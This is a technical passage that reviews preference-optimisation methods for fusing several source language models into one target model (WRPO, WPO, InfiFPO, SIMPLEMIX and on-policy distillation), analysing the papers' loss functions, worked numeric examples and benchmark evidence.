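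On five general benchmarks, all the methods scored within about two points of each other for each target. The abstract of *More is Less* credits multi-model data with better general performance, but the tables do not support this.

This conflicts less than it first appears to with the fusion papers, which report large gains from several sources. Wang and colleagues measured knowledge and commonsense reasoning, where FuseChat-3.0 and FuseRL also changed little, and did not run the conversational benchmarks where fusion gained most. The fusion papers include no safety benchmark. Wang and colleagues also did not try pairs in which one external model writes both answers, as in FuseChat-3.0 and FuseRL. Those pairs should avoid the damage if it came from easily recognised authorship, since house style cannot distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one, but not if it came from training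 on text the target would not have written. WRPO is more exposed under either explanation, because it pairs source answers with the target's own.

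## Training on source answers alone

WRPO grew out of a test in which DPO worked less well when the preferred answers came from source models than when the target model wrote both answers in each pair. Yang and colleagues used LLaMA3-8B-Instruct as the target and ten larger open models as sources. Each source wrote several answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM chose the best answer across all sources as the preferred one. The target wrote the dispreferred answer.

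Yang and colleagues blame distribution shift, a mismatch between the text a model trains on and the text it writes. The target's log-probabilities for the source answers were far from those for its own answers, and DPO on the mixed pairs closed little of the gap. But DPO measures only the change from the reference model, so a low starting probability shouldn't matter by itself. Something else about these pairs must make them poor training data.

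### Telling authors apart

In a mixed pair, a source always wrote the preferred answer and the target always wrote the dispreferred one. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the target sensitive to authorship, whether or not it learns anything about quality. An invented model with two adjustable numbers, $u$ and $v$, shows how the first kind of learning can crowd out the second. Suppose the DPO margin for a pair is

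$$m = u\,\Delta s + v\,\Delta q,$$

where $\Delta q$ is the difference in quality between the answers, and $\Delta s$ is 1 for a mixed pair and 0 if one model wrote both answers. A training step changes $u$ in proportion to $\sigma(-m)\,\Delta s$ and $v$ in proportion to $\sigma(-m)\,\Delta q$. Every mixed pair pushes $u$ upwards, while $\Delta q$ varies from prompt to prompt and is sometimes negative. Once $u$ reaches 5, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007 for answers of similar quality, so each pair teaches about 75 times less about quality than it did at the start. If the target wrote both answers, $\Delta s$ is zero and this shortcut disappears.

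The near-zero losses that Wang and colleagues saw when GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers fit this account, as do the internal rewards in WRPO's experiments. With the same learning rate and $\beta$, the margin grew to about 0.2 on pairs the target had written itself and to more than 1.0 on mixed pairs. Since $\beta$ was 0.01, the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities had shifted by about 20 on the target's own pairs and by more than 100 on the mixed pairs. The target performed worse after training on the mixed pairs, even though it learned to separate them much more sharply.

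A second problem is that the probability DPO removes from dispreferred answers goes disproportionately to the outputs that were already most likely under the model, as Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) show mathematically in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. In a mixed pair, making the target's bad answer less likely would then mostly raise the probability of other text of the target's own, and do little for the source's answer.

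Their experiments also suggest that fresh answers from the target help most when it has to move towards text it rarely writes. Training on the model's latest answers gave faster progress than training on older ones when the shortest answers, which it rarely wrote, earned the highest reward, but the age of the answers made little difference when those of average length earned the most. Fusion resembles the first case, since a source is useful largely because it writes things the target rarely would.

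A clear contrast between the models that wrote the two answers may make it easier for DPO to raise the probability of the preferred one, even though it also offers a shortcut. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on its own answers, it became less likely to write either the preferred or the dispreferred ones. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, where different models wrote the answers, became more likely to write the preferred answers and less likely to write the others. They suspect that the larger difference in meaning between the two answers helped. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes a common safeguard, which is to add a supervised term to the loss that directly raises the preferred answer's probability.

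### Reweighting the pairs

An earlier remedy keeps the answers of other models but gives less weight to pairs that the target would be unlikely to write. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from a thought experiment. Draw two answers from the current target and keep them only if the preference dataset happens to contain that pair. Each pair would then turn up with a frequency proportional to the product of its two probabilities, so the same product can serve as a weight on the DPO loss:

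$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}} = -\,w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma(m).$$

Whole-answer probabilities are far too small and variable to use directly. Zhou and colleagues take an average over tokens instead, and divide each token's probability by the probability that a token sampled from the target would have on average:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

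Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. For example, if the target assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three tokens, the denominator is 0.46. The most likely token then contributes a factor of 1.30 and the least likely a factor of 0.22. Without the division, the target's own answers would get low weights wherever many continuations were plausible.

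The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval-2, averaged over five training runs. In the hybrid data, the target wrote five answers to each prompt and GPT-4-turbo wrote a sixth. GPT-4-turbo also scored all six.

| Training answers | Mistral 7B: DPO | Mistral 7B: WPO | Llama-3 8B: DPO | Llama-3 8B: WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, all from other models | 20.6 | 24.4 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
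| Hybrid | 37.9 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

Reweighting helped in every case, though replacing the answers helped more. (The hybrid data also had a newer source and a different judge, so authorship accounts for only some of the difference between the rows.)

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a proper correction divides the target's probability for an answer by the probability under the model that generated it, because a dataset already over-represents the answers that model was likely to generate. WPO's weights leave out the divisor, but WPO still consistently beat DPO in that paper's experiments. A developer who has only the sources' text could not compute the divisor anyway.

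Zhou and colleagues then applied the weight to one answer at a time. Weighting by the dispreferred answer alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the preferred answer alone usually did worse than plain DPO. They conclude that the dispreferred answers should come from the target model and that it matters less where the preferred ones come from.

That advice seems to recommend the mixed pairs that failed in WRPO's preliminary test. The most likely explanation for the different results is that authorship always predicted the label in WRPO's mixed pairs, but not in Zhou and colleagues' data. In UltraFeedback, other models wrote both answers, and in the hybrid data, the target model could have written the preferred answer too.

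### How WRPO works

WRPO keeps the source answer but adds a preferred answer from the target, so that authorship no longer separates everything preferred from everything dispreferred. Each training example has four parts:

- the prompt $x$;
- $y_{w_s}$, the source answer that ArmoRM scored highest;
- $y_{w_t}$, the target's own highest-scoring answer;
- $y_l$, the target's own lowest-scoring answer.

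Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for an answer's internal reward, defined as in DPO. WRPO takes a weighted average of the internal rewards of the two preferred answers:

$$\hat r_w = \alpha\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_{w_s}) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_{w_t}).$$

The loss is DPO's loss with this average in place of the single preferred answer's reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WRPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

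The fusion coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much the source answer counts. At $\alpha=0$ the method is DPO on the target's own answers, and at $\alpha=1$ it is DPO on mixed pairs. The method uses ArmoRM's scores to choose the three answers but not in the loss, so a small difference in score counts as much as a large one.

The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_w\big)\Big[\alpha\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{w_s}\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{w_t}\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

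Each step raises the likelihood of the two preferred answers, in the proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and lowers that of the dispreferred one. The factor in front shrinks as the margin grows. As an invented example, suppose the internal rewards at some point in training are 0.60 for the source answer, 0.05 for the target's best answer and −0.15 for its worst.

| $\alpha$ | Margin | Loss | Push up, source answer | Push up, target's best | Push down, target's worst |
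|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

At $\alpha=1$, the source answer's large reward makes it appear that the model has nearly learned the pair already, so training discourages the target's bad answer less. At $\alpha=0.1$, the training signal stays close to that of the target's own pair.

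Yang and colleagues raise $\alpha$ steadily during training, which they describe as gradually shifting reliance from the target's answers to the sources'. The shift was small in the main experiment, where $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.1 and the source answer received on average a twentieth of the upward push. They also tried final values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. As the final value rose, the model got better at separating source text from target text, measured by the share of held-out examples in which the source answer had a higher internal reward than the target's worst. But the win rate on AlpacaEval-2 first fell and then recovered, so better separation did not reliably mean better answers.

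The method needs the target's weights, one reward model and text from the sources. Training took about 16% longer than DPO. The number of sources did not change this, because they generate all their answers before training begins. The 16% excludes the time spent generating those answers. With ten sources each generating five answers per prompt, about 64,000 prompts yield about 3.2 million answers, all of which ArmoRM must score.

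### How much of the gain comes from the sources

The ten sources had between 9 and 236 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the target on the winning source answers for a third of the prompts. The fine-tuned target then wrote five answers to each remaining prompt for use in WRPO training. The table compares the result with several alternatives. The second row shows the target without fine-tuning, which is another team's public model, trained with DPO on its own answers to the same prompts.

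| Model | AlpacaEval-2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target before training | 26.0 | 20.6 | 7.23 |
| DPO on own answers, no fine-tuning | 48.2 | 35.2 | 7.46 |
| Fine-tuning on source answers | 27.2 | 24.7 | 7.36 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on own answers | 50.7 | 40.2 | 7.61 |
| Fine-tuning, then WRPO | 55.9 | 46.2 | 7.63 |
| Mistral-Large, a source | 54.3 | 70.4 | 8.57 |

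WRPO gained 29.9 points on AlpacaEval-2. Fine-tuning on source answers contributed 1.2 points, DPO on the target's own answers 23.5, and including source answers in the WRPO loss 5.2. By this count, source answers account for about a fifth of the gain, or about a quarter when measured against the target that never saw a source answer. On Arena-Hard, the corresponding shares are 39% and 43%. On MT-Bench, replacing DPO with WRPO added only 0.02 points.

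The target's improvement on AlpacaEval-2 therefore came mainly from learning which of its own answers ArmoRM, a single external model, scored higher. The ten sources supplied better text, but training on it contributed less.

The 5.2-point advantage over DPO is probably real, because Zhou and colleagues' five runs with the same Llama-3 model had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points on this measure. Adding source answers helped less with other training objectives, raising the win rate from 53.9% to 55.8% with SimPO and from 51.1% to 53.3% with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin. Chance could explain more of these smaller gains.

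Yang and colleagues also removed each preferred answer in turn. Without the target's own preferred answer, WRPO lost 25.8 points on AlpacaEval-2 if the target had not first been fine-tuned on source answers, and 6.3 points if it had. Without the source answer, it lost 3.5 and 5.2 points, respectively. Without fine-tuning, mixed pairs alone therefore scored 22.3 points below the target's own pairs, but with fine-tuning the gap was only 1.1 points. If DPO without fine-tuning reached 48.2 in this experiment too, as it did in the table, then mixed pairs without fine-tuning left the target at about 26, where it began. Fine-tuning on source answers narrows the difference between the source and target models' answers, which would explain the smaller gap.

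Fine-tuning lowered the target's average over six other benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics from 68.0 to 63.5, and its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 75.2 to 62.8. WRPO raised the average to 69.1, compared with 67.2 for DPO, but the GSM8K score recovered only to 71.6.

Two of the paper's comparisons make fusion look better than it is. Yang and colleagues report that WRPO with five sources beat FuseLLM and its successor FuseChat, which match probability distributions, by 17.5 and 15.4 points on AlpacaEval-2. But DPO with no sources beat both by more than 10 points, so the comparison mostly reflects the benefit of preference training. They also note that the 8-billion-parameter target outscored every source on AlpacaEval-2, but six of the ten sources beat it on Arena-Hard, and all ten did on MT-Bench.

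### Adding more sources

| Sources | AlpacaEval-2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 52.3 | 7.54 |
| 5 | 53.5 | 7.42 |
| 10 | 55.9 | 7.63 |

Win rates on AlpacaEval-2 rose with each added source. With only one source, Gemma-2-27B, the win rate was below the 50.7 achieved by fine-tuning on all ten and then applying DPO to the target's own answers. Adding sources brings in different kinds of answers, but it also gives ArmoRM more candidates, from five per prompt with one source to fifty with ten. Drawing fifty answers from a single source would separate the two effects, but the paper does not report such a test.

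The paper compares two groups of five sources with no models in common. They scored 53.5 and 53.7, which suggests that results do not depend on one source. Using ArmoRM's second choice among the sources instead of its first lowered the ten-source result from 55.9 to 53.7.

ArmoRM chose answers from some of the ten source models much more often than from others. Mistral-Large supplied 28.24% of the winning answers, Gemma-2-27B 15.45% and Phi-3-medium only 2.49%. DeepSeek-V2-Chat supplied 6.2%, fewer than Gemma-2-9B's 9.9%, even though it scored 68.3 on Arena-Hard and Gemma-2-9B scored 40.8. Arena-Hard uses different prompts, so this doesn't prove that ArmoRM was wrong, but with another reward model, the target could well have been trained on a different mix of sources.

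Yang and colleagues also tried adding a bad answer from the winning source as a second dispreferred answer, which reduced the win rate to 54.0%. ArmoRM gave these bad source answers an average score of 0.158, compared with 0.152 for the target's own best answers, so the loss pushed the target away from text better than what it usually wrote.

### Later evidence on mixing authors

These experiments used models from 2024, and later work indicates that the best balance between source and target answers depends heavily on the target. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that answers from the model in training were three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The paper proposes that a model first needs varied answers to learn a preference, then high-quality ones to refine it. Zhou and colleagues had similarly found that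 Mistral did slightly better on other models' answers and Llama-3 did better on its own, which they attributed to Mistral's weaker starting point. WRPO's target was a Llama-3 model, so a weaker target might owe more of its improvement to the sources.

A much simpler recipe may capture some of WRPO's benefit. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) combined equal numbers of response pairs from other models and from the target model, then ran ordinary DPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval-2 with the mixture, 27.9% with only the other models' pairs and 27.3% with only its own. For a partly trained Tülu 3 model, the figures were 20.6%, 14.2% and 15.2%, in the same order. All the methods used the same number of pairs, so the mixture's advantage did not come from more data. The paper did not compare the mixture with WRPO.

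Pairs written entirely by other models caused none of the damage that WRPO's mixed pairs did. In these pairs, as in UltraFeedback generally, other models wrote both answers, so the target model's style never distinguished the rejected one. Training Llama-3.1 on its own answers gave a higher win rate than training on other models' answers in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), but a lower one in creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). These differences are rough because each category covers only part of an 805-question benchmark.

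*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the dispreferred answers worse adds little once the contrast is sufficient. This is a reason to keep stronger sources involved. But the delta learning experiments show that the limit is not strict, since an 8-billion-parameter model improved after training on answers from smaller models.

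FuseChat-3.0 and FuseRL, later papers from the WRPO group, replace WRPO's mixed pairs with same-source pairs. FuseRL, by Zhong and colleagues, also draws on every source for each prompt, whereas WRPO keeps only the best source answer.

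## Using the probabilities that source models assign to answers

WRPO, FuseChat-3.0 and FuseRL use only the text that source models write. But a language model also assigns a probability to any answer, including one written by another model, and the difference between its probabilities for two answers can be used as a preference. InfiFPO (NeurIPS 2025) puts these preferences into the DPO loss by replacing the reference model with a combination of the source models.

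### What access the method needs

The pivot model in *InfiFPO* is the target, so training it requires access to its weights. Cai and colleagues write in their survey that InfiFPO absorbs the sources' advantages "without direct pivot model access", which can't be literally true. They may have meant the source models. InfiFPO needs each source's log-probability for both answers in every preference pair, but not the sources' weights, hidden states or token distributions.

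The table compares this with the other two kinds of fusion. The last column assumes an answer of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000.

| Type of method | Example | What each source must supply | Vocabulary matching | Probabilities stored per source and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | WRPO | Written answers | Not needed | None |
| Whole-answer probability | InfiFPO | Written answers, and the log-probability of any answer it is given | Not needed | 1 |
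| Token distribution | FuseLLM | A probability for every vocabulary entry at every position | Needed if vocabularies differ | 50 million |

A recent text-only method, *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), distils reasoning from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 using only the solutions they write out.

InfiFPO's sources were all open models that the researchers could run themselves. A closed model could serve as a source only if its provider returned log-probabilities for text the customer submitted. Log-probabilities for the model's own output would not be enough, because other models wrote most of the answers.

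The source models do not change during training, so the researchers computed all the log-probabilities beforehand and never had to load a source model alongside the target. Computing them took about eight GPU-hours for five sources.

### Combining several sources into one reference

Ordinary RLHF penalises the target for moving away from one reference model. InfiFPO starts from an objective called FuseRLHF, which has a separate penalty for each source model $\pi_i$:

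$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i\big).$$

The weights $\gamma_i$ are never negative and sum to one. The target's own starting version counts as one of the sources. Each penalty is an average over the answers that $\pi$ writes, so they combine into one:

$$\sum_{i}\gamma_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{fu}}(y\mid x)}\right], \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{fu}}(y\mid x)=\prod_{i}\pi_i(y\mid x)^{\gamma_i}.$$

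The fused reference $\pi_{\mathrm{fu}}$ is a weighted geometric mean of the sources' probabilities, so one very low probability is enough to pull it down. For example, if two equally weighted sources give an answer probabilities of 0.08 and 0.0002, the geometric mean is 0.004, while the ordinary average is about 0.04.

The rest of the DPO derivation carries over with $\pi_{\mathrm{fu}}$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and gives the loss

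$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{fu}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{fu}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The fused probabilities do not sum to one, but the normalising factor cancels, as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the normalised geometric mean gives the exact solution to an objective of this form. An earlier method used a weighted harmonic mean as an approximation.

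However, InfiFPO first states its goal differently, as maximising reward while keeping $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi)$ small for every source. When it turns these constraints into penalties, it swaps the two models to get $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)$, which changes the problem. The original divergence averages over the source's answers and becomes large if the target rarely writes something that the source often writes. The reversed divergence averages over the target's answers and becomes large if the target often writes something that the source rarely would. A target could therefore satisfy the reversed version by copying only a small part of what the sources can do.

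*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also solves the problem with the original order. The sources then combine as an ordinary weighted average, $\bar\pi=\sum_i\gamma_i\pi_i$, and the best model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\bar\pi(y\mid x)}{\lambda(x)-r(x,y)},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r=\lambda(x)-\beta\,\bar\pi/\pi^*$. A preference loss built on this equation would compare ratios of probabilities, where DPO compares their logarithms. It would also treat an answer as plausible if even one source were likely to write it, whereas the geometric mean requires some support from all of them. So InfiFPO's loss follows from the penalties but not from the constraints that the paper uses to motivate them.

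### Normalisation, clipping and selection

The loss above performed badly in practice, and InfiFPO makes three changes to it.

Length normalisation divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer, as counted by the model that assigned it. The paper normalises because some tokenisers split the same text into more pieces, which lowers the sum of the log-probabilities. It attributes the extra pieces to larger vocabularies, although a larger vocabulary usually gives fewer pieces because it has more long tokens. But normalisation can create differences between models. If two sources both give an answer a total log-probability of −60, and one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their averages are −0.6 and −0.5. Normalisation also changes how long answers compare with short ones, as it did in FuseChat-3.0's version of DPO, which used no source probabilities.

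InfiFPO uses probability clipping to stop weak sources from misleading the target. If a source gives the preferred answer a lower probability than the initial target did, or the dispreferred answer a higher one, InfiFPO uses the initial target's probability instead.

For each example, max-margin selection gives all the weight to one source. The researchers also tried equal weights and weights based on the probability each source assigned to the answer, but both gave lower scores.

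The combined effect is easier to see with some new notation. Let $g$ be a model's normalised log-probability for the preferred answer minus that for the dispreferred one. Write $g_\theta$ for the current target, $g_0$ for the initial target, and $g_s$ for the selected source after clipping. The final loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(g_\theta-g_0-\delta)\big),\qquad \delta=g_s-g_0 .$$

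If $\delta$ is zero, this is DPO with length normalisation. Clipping makes the source's value for the preferred answer at least the initial target's, and its value for the dispreferred answer at most the initial target's, so $\delta$ is never negative. The sources' probabilities therefore affect training through one number per pair, $\delta$, an extra margin that the target must reach before the pair's effect on training weakens.

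### What clipping does to a wrong label

An invented pair of answers shows how much the sources can change the effect of the reward model's label. Suppose the initial target gives both answers a normalised log-probability of −1.0, and $\beta$ is 2.5, as in InfiFPO's experiments. In length-normalised DPO, the pair's gradient weight ($\sigma$ of the negative margin) would start at 0.50. The table shows the starting weight for four possible sources.

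| Source | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Weight without clipping | Values after clipping | Weight with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly contradicts the label | −1.4 | −0.8 | 0.18 | −1.0 and −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Rates both answers equally | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.50 | −0.7 and −1.0 | 0.68 |
| Slightly contradicts the label | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.44 | −0.5 and −1.0 | 0.78 |
| Supports the label | −0.6 | −1.3 | 0.85 | −0.6 and −1.3 | 0.85 |

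Clipping lets a source increase a label's weight but not reduce it. Without clipping, the source that clearly contradicts the label would cut the weight to 0.18, so a wrong label would do much less damage. With clipping, the weight is 0.50, the same as without the source. The supporting source raises the weight to 0.85, and it doesn't fall back to 0.50 until the target's own gap between the answers reaches 0.7.

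The third source assigns a higher probability to the dispreferred answer than to the preferred one, but clipping turns this into support for the label. Clipping treats the two answers separately, and the source gives both a higher probability than the initial target does. Applying the same clipping rule to two probabilities never reverses their order, which is why *InfiFPO* argues that clipping "cannot invert preferences", but the method uses different rules for the preferred and dispreferred answers.

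The order of clipping and selection also matters. Suppose another source gives the preferred answer −1.9 and the dispreferred one −0.5, so that it differs from the target more than any source in the table. If selection came first, this source would be selected and clipping would then reduce its contribution to zero, leaving a weight of 0.50. If clipping came first, this source would no longer differ from the target, so the supporting source would be selected, with a weight of 0.85.

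The paper's overview and worked example both put clipping first, but the paper gives two different selection rules. Its formula picks the source whose probability for an answer differs most from the current target's. The worked example picks what the paper calls the "smartest" source, the one with the largest gap between the preferred and dispreferred answers after clipping. This is the source that most strongly supports the reward model's label.

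This rule makes an outlier more influential as the number of sources grows. Suppose each source has an 80% chance of supporting a correct label and a 20% chance of supporting a wrong one, independently of the others. With one source, a correct label is four times as likely as a wrong one to receive extra weight. With five, at least one source supports nearly every correct label but also 67% of the wrong ones, so the extra weight distinguishes correct labels from wrong ones much less well. Real sources are not independent, and how strongly they support a label also matters, but averaging their support would avoid this particular problem.

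Clipping and selection also invalidate the derivation from FuseRLHF, because the proof requires one fixed reference for all answers to a prompt. With clipping, the reference probability of an answer depends on whether the reward model labelled it preferred or dispreferred. With selection, the source changes from one example to the next, and under the published formula it can also change as the target learns. InfiFPO may still be a good training method, but the evidence for its final form has to come from experiments.

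### The experiment with Phi-4

The target was Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. The sources were three general models (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-3-12B) and two Qwen models specialised in code and mathematics. The researchers used the specialised models' probabilities only on data from their own subjects.

The dataset had 150,000 prompts, with 60,000 on general topics and 45,000 each on mathematics and code. Each source model generated four answers to a prompt, and the target model generated eight. A Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters scored the answers, and the highest-scoring answer was labelled preferred and the lowest-scoring dispreferred. Unlike FuseChat-3.0, the project used the reward model even for mathematics and code, where a program could have checked the answers.

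The target first learned to imitate the preferred answers for half the prompts, then received preference training on the other half. DPO and WRPO used the same two stages. The table also includes FuseLLM, FuseChat and InfiFusion, which match token distributions. These methods used only three of the sources because matching more vocabularies was too complicated, so the researchers also ran InfiFPO with those three sources.

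| Training | Average of 11 benchmarks | BBH (reasoning) | HumanEval (code) | Average of the other nine | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 at the start | 79.95 | 68.84 | 83.54 | 80.79 | – |
| Fine-tuning only | 81.57 | 74.66 | 86.59 | 81.78 | 15 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.67 | 77.86 | 84.76 | 82.97 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning, then WRPO | 82.80 | 78.18 | 86.59 | 82.89 | 57 |
| Fine-tuning, then InfiFPO | 83.33 | 82.02 | 87.80 | 82.98 | 58 |
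| InfiFPO, three sources | 82.74 | 81.26 | 85.98 | 82.54 | 55 |
| FuseLLM, three sources | 81.46 | 77.62 | 84.00 | 81.60 | 225 |
| FuseChat, three sources | 82.12 | 83.37 | 84.15 | 81.75 | 650 |
| InfiFusion, three sources | 82.38 | 80.94 | 83.54 | 82.41 | 160 |

InfiFPO raised the average score by 3.38 points. Fine-tuning contributed 1.62 of those points, adding DPO contributed another 1.10, and using InfiFPO instead of DPO contributed the remaining 0.66. Almost all of that 0.66 came from two benchmarks, BBH and HumanEval, where InfiFPO beat DPO by 4.2 and 3.0 points. The two methods were level on the other nine.

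The 3.0-point gain on HumanEval amounts to only five more correct programs, because the benchmark has 164 problems. The BBH gain is more convincing, because Phi-4 started far behind general sources such as Gemma-3, which scored 85.7, and so could learn from them. Some of the BBH gain could come from learning to present answers in the expected format, since the test software extracts answers by matching text patterns.

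The comparison with token-distribution methods is weaker evidence for using source probabilities than it appears. InfiFPO with three sources beat InfiFusion by 0.36 points and used about a third of the GPU-hours. But DPO, which used no source probabilities, also beat InfiFusion and took slightly less time than InfiFPO. As in WRPO's comparison with FuseLLM and FuseChat, much of the advantage may come from preference training, which the token-distribution methods left out. The GPU-hours probably also exclude the compute used to write and score more than three million answers.

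### Separating the sources from the other changes

The researchers removed normalisation and clipping in turn.

| Length normalisation | Clipping | Mathematics | Code | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.72 | 78.42 | 79.51 |
| No | Yes | 74.39 | 81.32 | 81.41 |
| Yes | No | 75.06 | 83.99 | 82.86 |
| Yes | Yes | 75.80 | 85.15 | 83.33 |

Without either change, preference training lowered the target's score from 81.57 after fine-tuning to below Phi-4's original score. Normalisation accounted for most of the improvement. In a similar test with three source models, removing "sequence alignment", probably the paper's name for the same normalisation, lowered the average from 82.74 to 80.82.

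InfiFPO divides by length, but the paper's formula for DPO does not. Some of InfiFPO's 0.66-point advantage over DPO could therefore come from length normalisation, which needs no source models. Training DPO with length normalisation on the same pairs would test this, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

The best evidence that the source probabilities help is the comparison with IPO. The paper's version of IPO already normalises for length, so the main change is the replacement of the reference model, which raised the average from 82.38 to 83.15. This doesn't show that the probabilities identify which pairs deserve extra weight. Since $\delta$ is never negative, InfiFPO requires a larger margin than the original method, and a larger margin might help whichever pairs received it. Shuffling the values of $\delta$ between pairs would test this.

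Clipping added 0.47 points once normalisation was in place. This may be because the Skywork model was usually right when a source contradicted its label, or because the target model benefited from larger updates.

The researchers also added the sources one at a time:

| Sources | Model added | Mathematics | Code | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 74.91 | 81.91 | 81.54 |
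| 2 | Mistral-Small | 75.53 | 82.49 | 82.20 |
| 3 | Qwen2.5-Coder | 75.60 | 83.99 | 82.74 |
| 4 | Gemma-3 | 75.25 | 85.21 | 83.14 |
| 5 | Qwen2.5-Math | 75.80 | 85.15 | 83.33 |

InfiFPO's average score rises with each added source, but its score with one source is oddly low at 81.54, more than a point below DPO and no better than fine-tuning alone. The paper does not explain this or state whether the training answers stayed the same as the number of sources changed.

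If the answers came only from the sources in use, the one-source target may have scored low because it learned from a much narrower pool than the DPO baseline did. The table would then mostly measure the effect of having more answers. If the answers stayed the same, Qwen2.5-Instruct's probabilities made preference training worse than DPO. It would then be odd for additional sources to undo that loss, because under the worked example's rule they can only make $\delta$ larger. The first explanation seems more likely.

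InfiFPO's lead over WRPO could also be due to chance, because the paper gives a single figure for each setting, without repeated runs or error bars. Nobody appears to have replicated the results independently. But InfiFPO also beat WRPO by 0.6 to 1.0 points in six other comparisons, three with different amounts of training data and three with smaller Qwen targets, so chance is unlikely to explain all the results. Length normalisation could explain them, since the paper's formula for WRPO doesn't include it.

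### On-policy distillation

In 2026, several large developers used source probabilities in a more direct way. In on-policy distillation, the target writes an answer and a source model, usually called the teacher, evaluates every token of it. *GLM-5* (2026) gives the training signal for token $y_t$ as

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the target gives it 0.3, the signal is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.2, the signal is −1.39 and training makes it less likely.

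Summing these signals over an answer gives the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the whole answer to the target's. Its average over the target's answers is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}})$, which is the penalty in FuseRLHF with one source and no reward. On-policy distillation is therefore close to running FuseRLHF directly. InfiFPO avoids running it directly because the target would have to generate new answers throughout training, and every source would have to evaluate them.

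The developers use the method in different places:

- DeepSeek-V4's developers trained separate experts in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then used on-policy distillation as their main way of merging them into one model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counts more than ten teachers.
- GLM-5's developers used it as the last stage of training. The teachers were earlier checkpoints of the model, and the purpose was to recover skills that later training had eroded.
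- NVIDIA placed it in the middle of a longer sequence for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), after reinforcement learning on tool use and scientific reasoning and before further training on human preferences, long documents and code.

At each position, the GLM-5 formula uses only the probabilities of the token that the target wrote, which gives a noisy estimate of how much the teacher and target differ. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead compares their probabilities across the whole vocabulary. Its developers found that this made training more stable.

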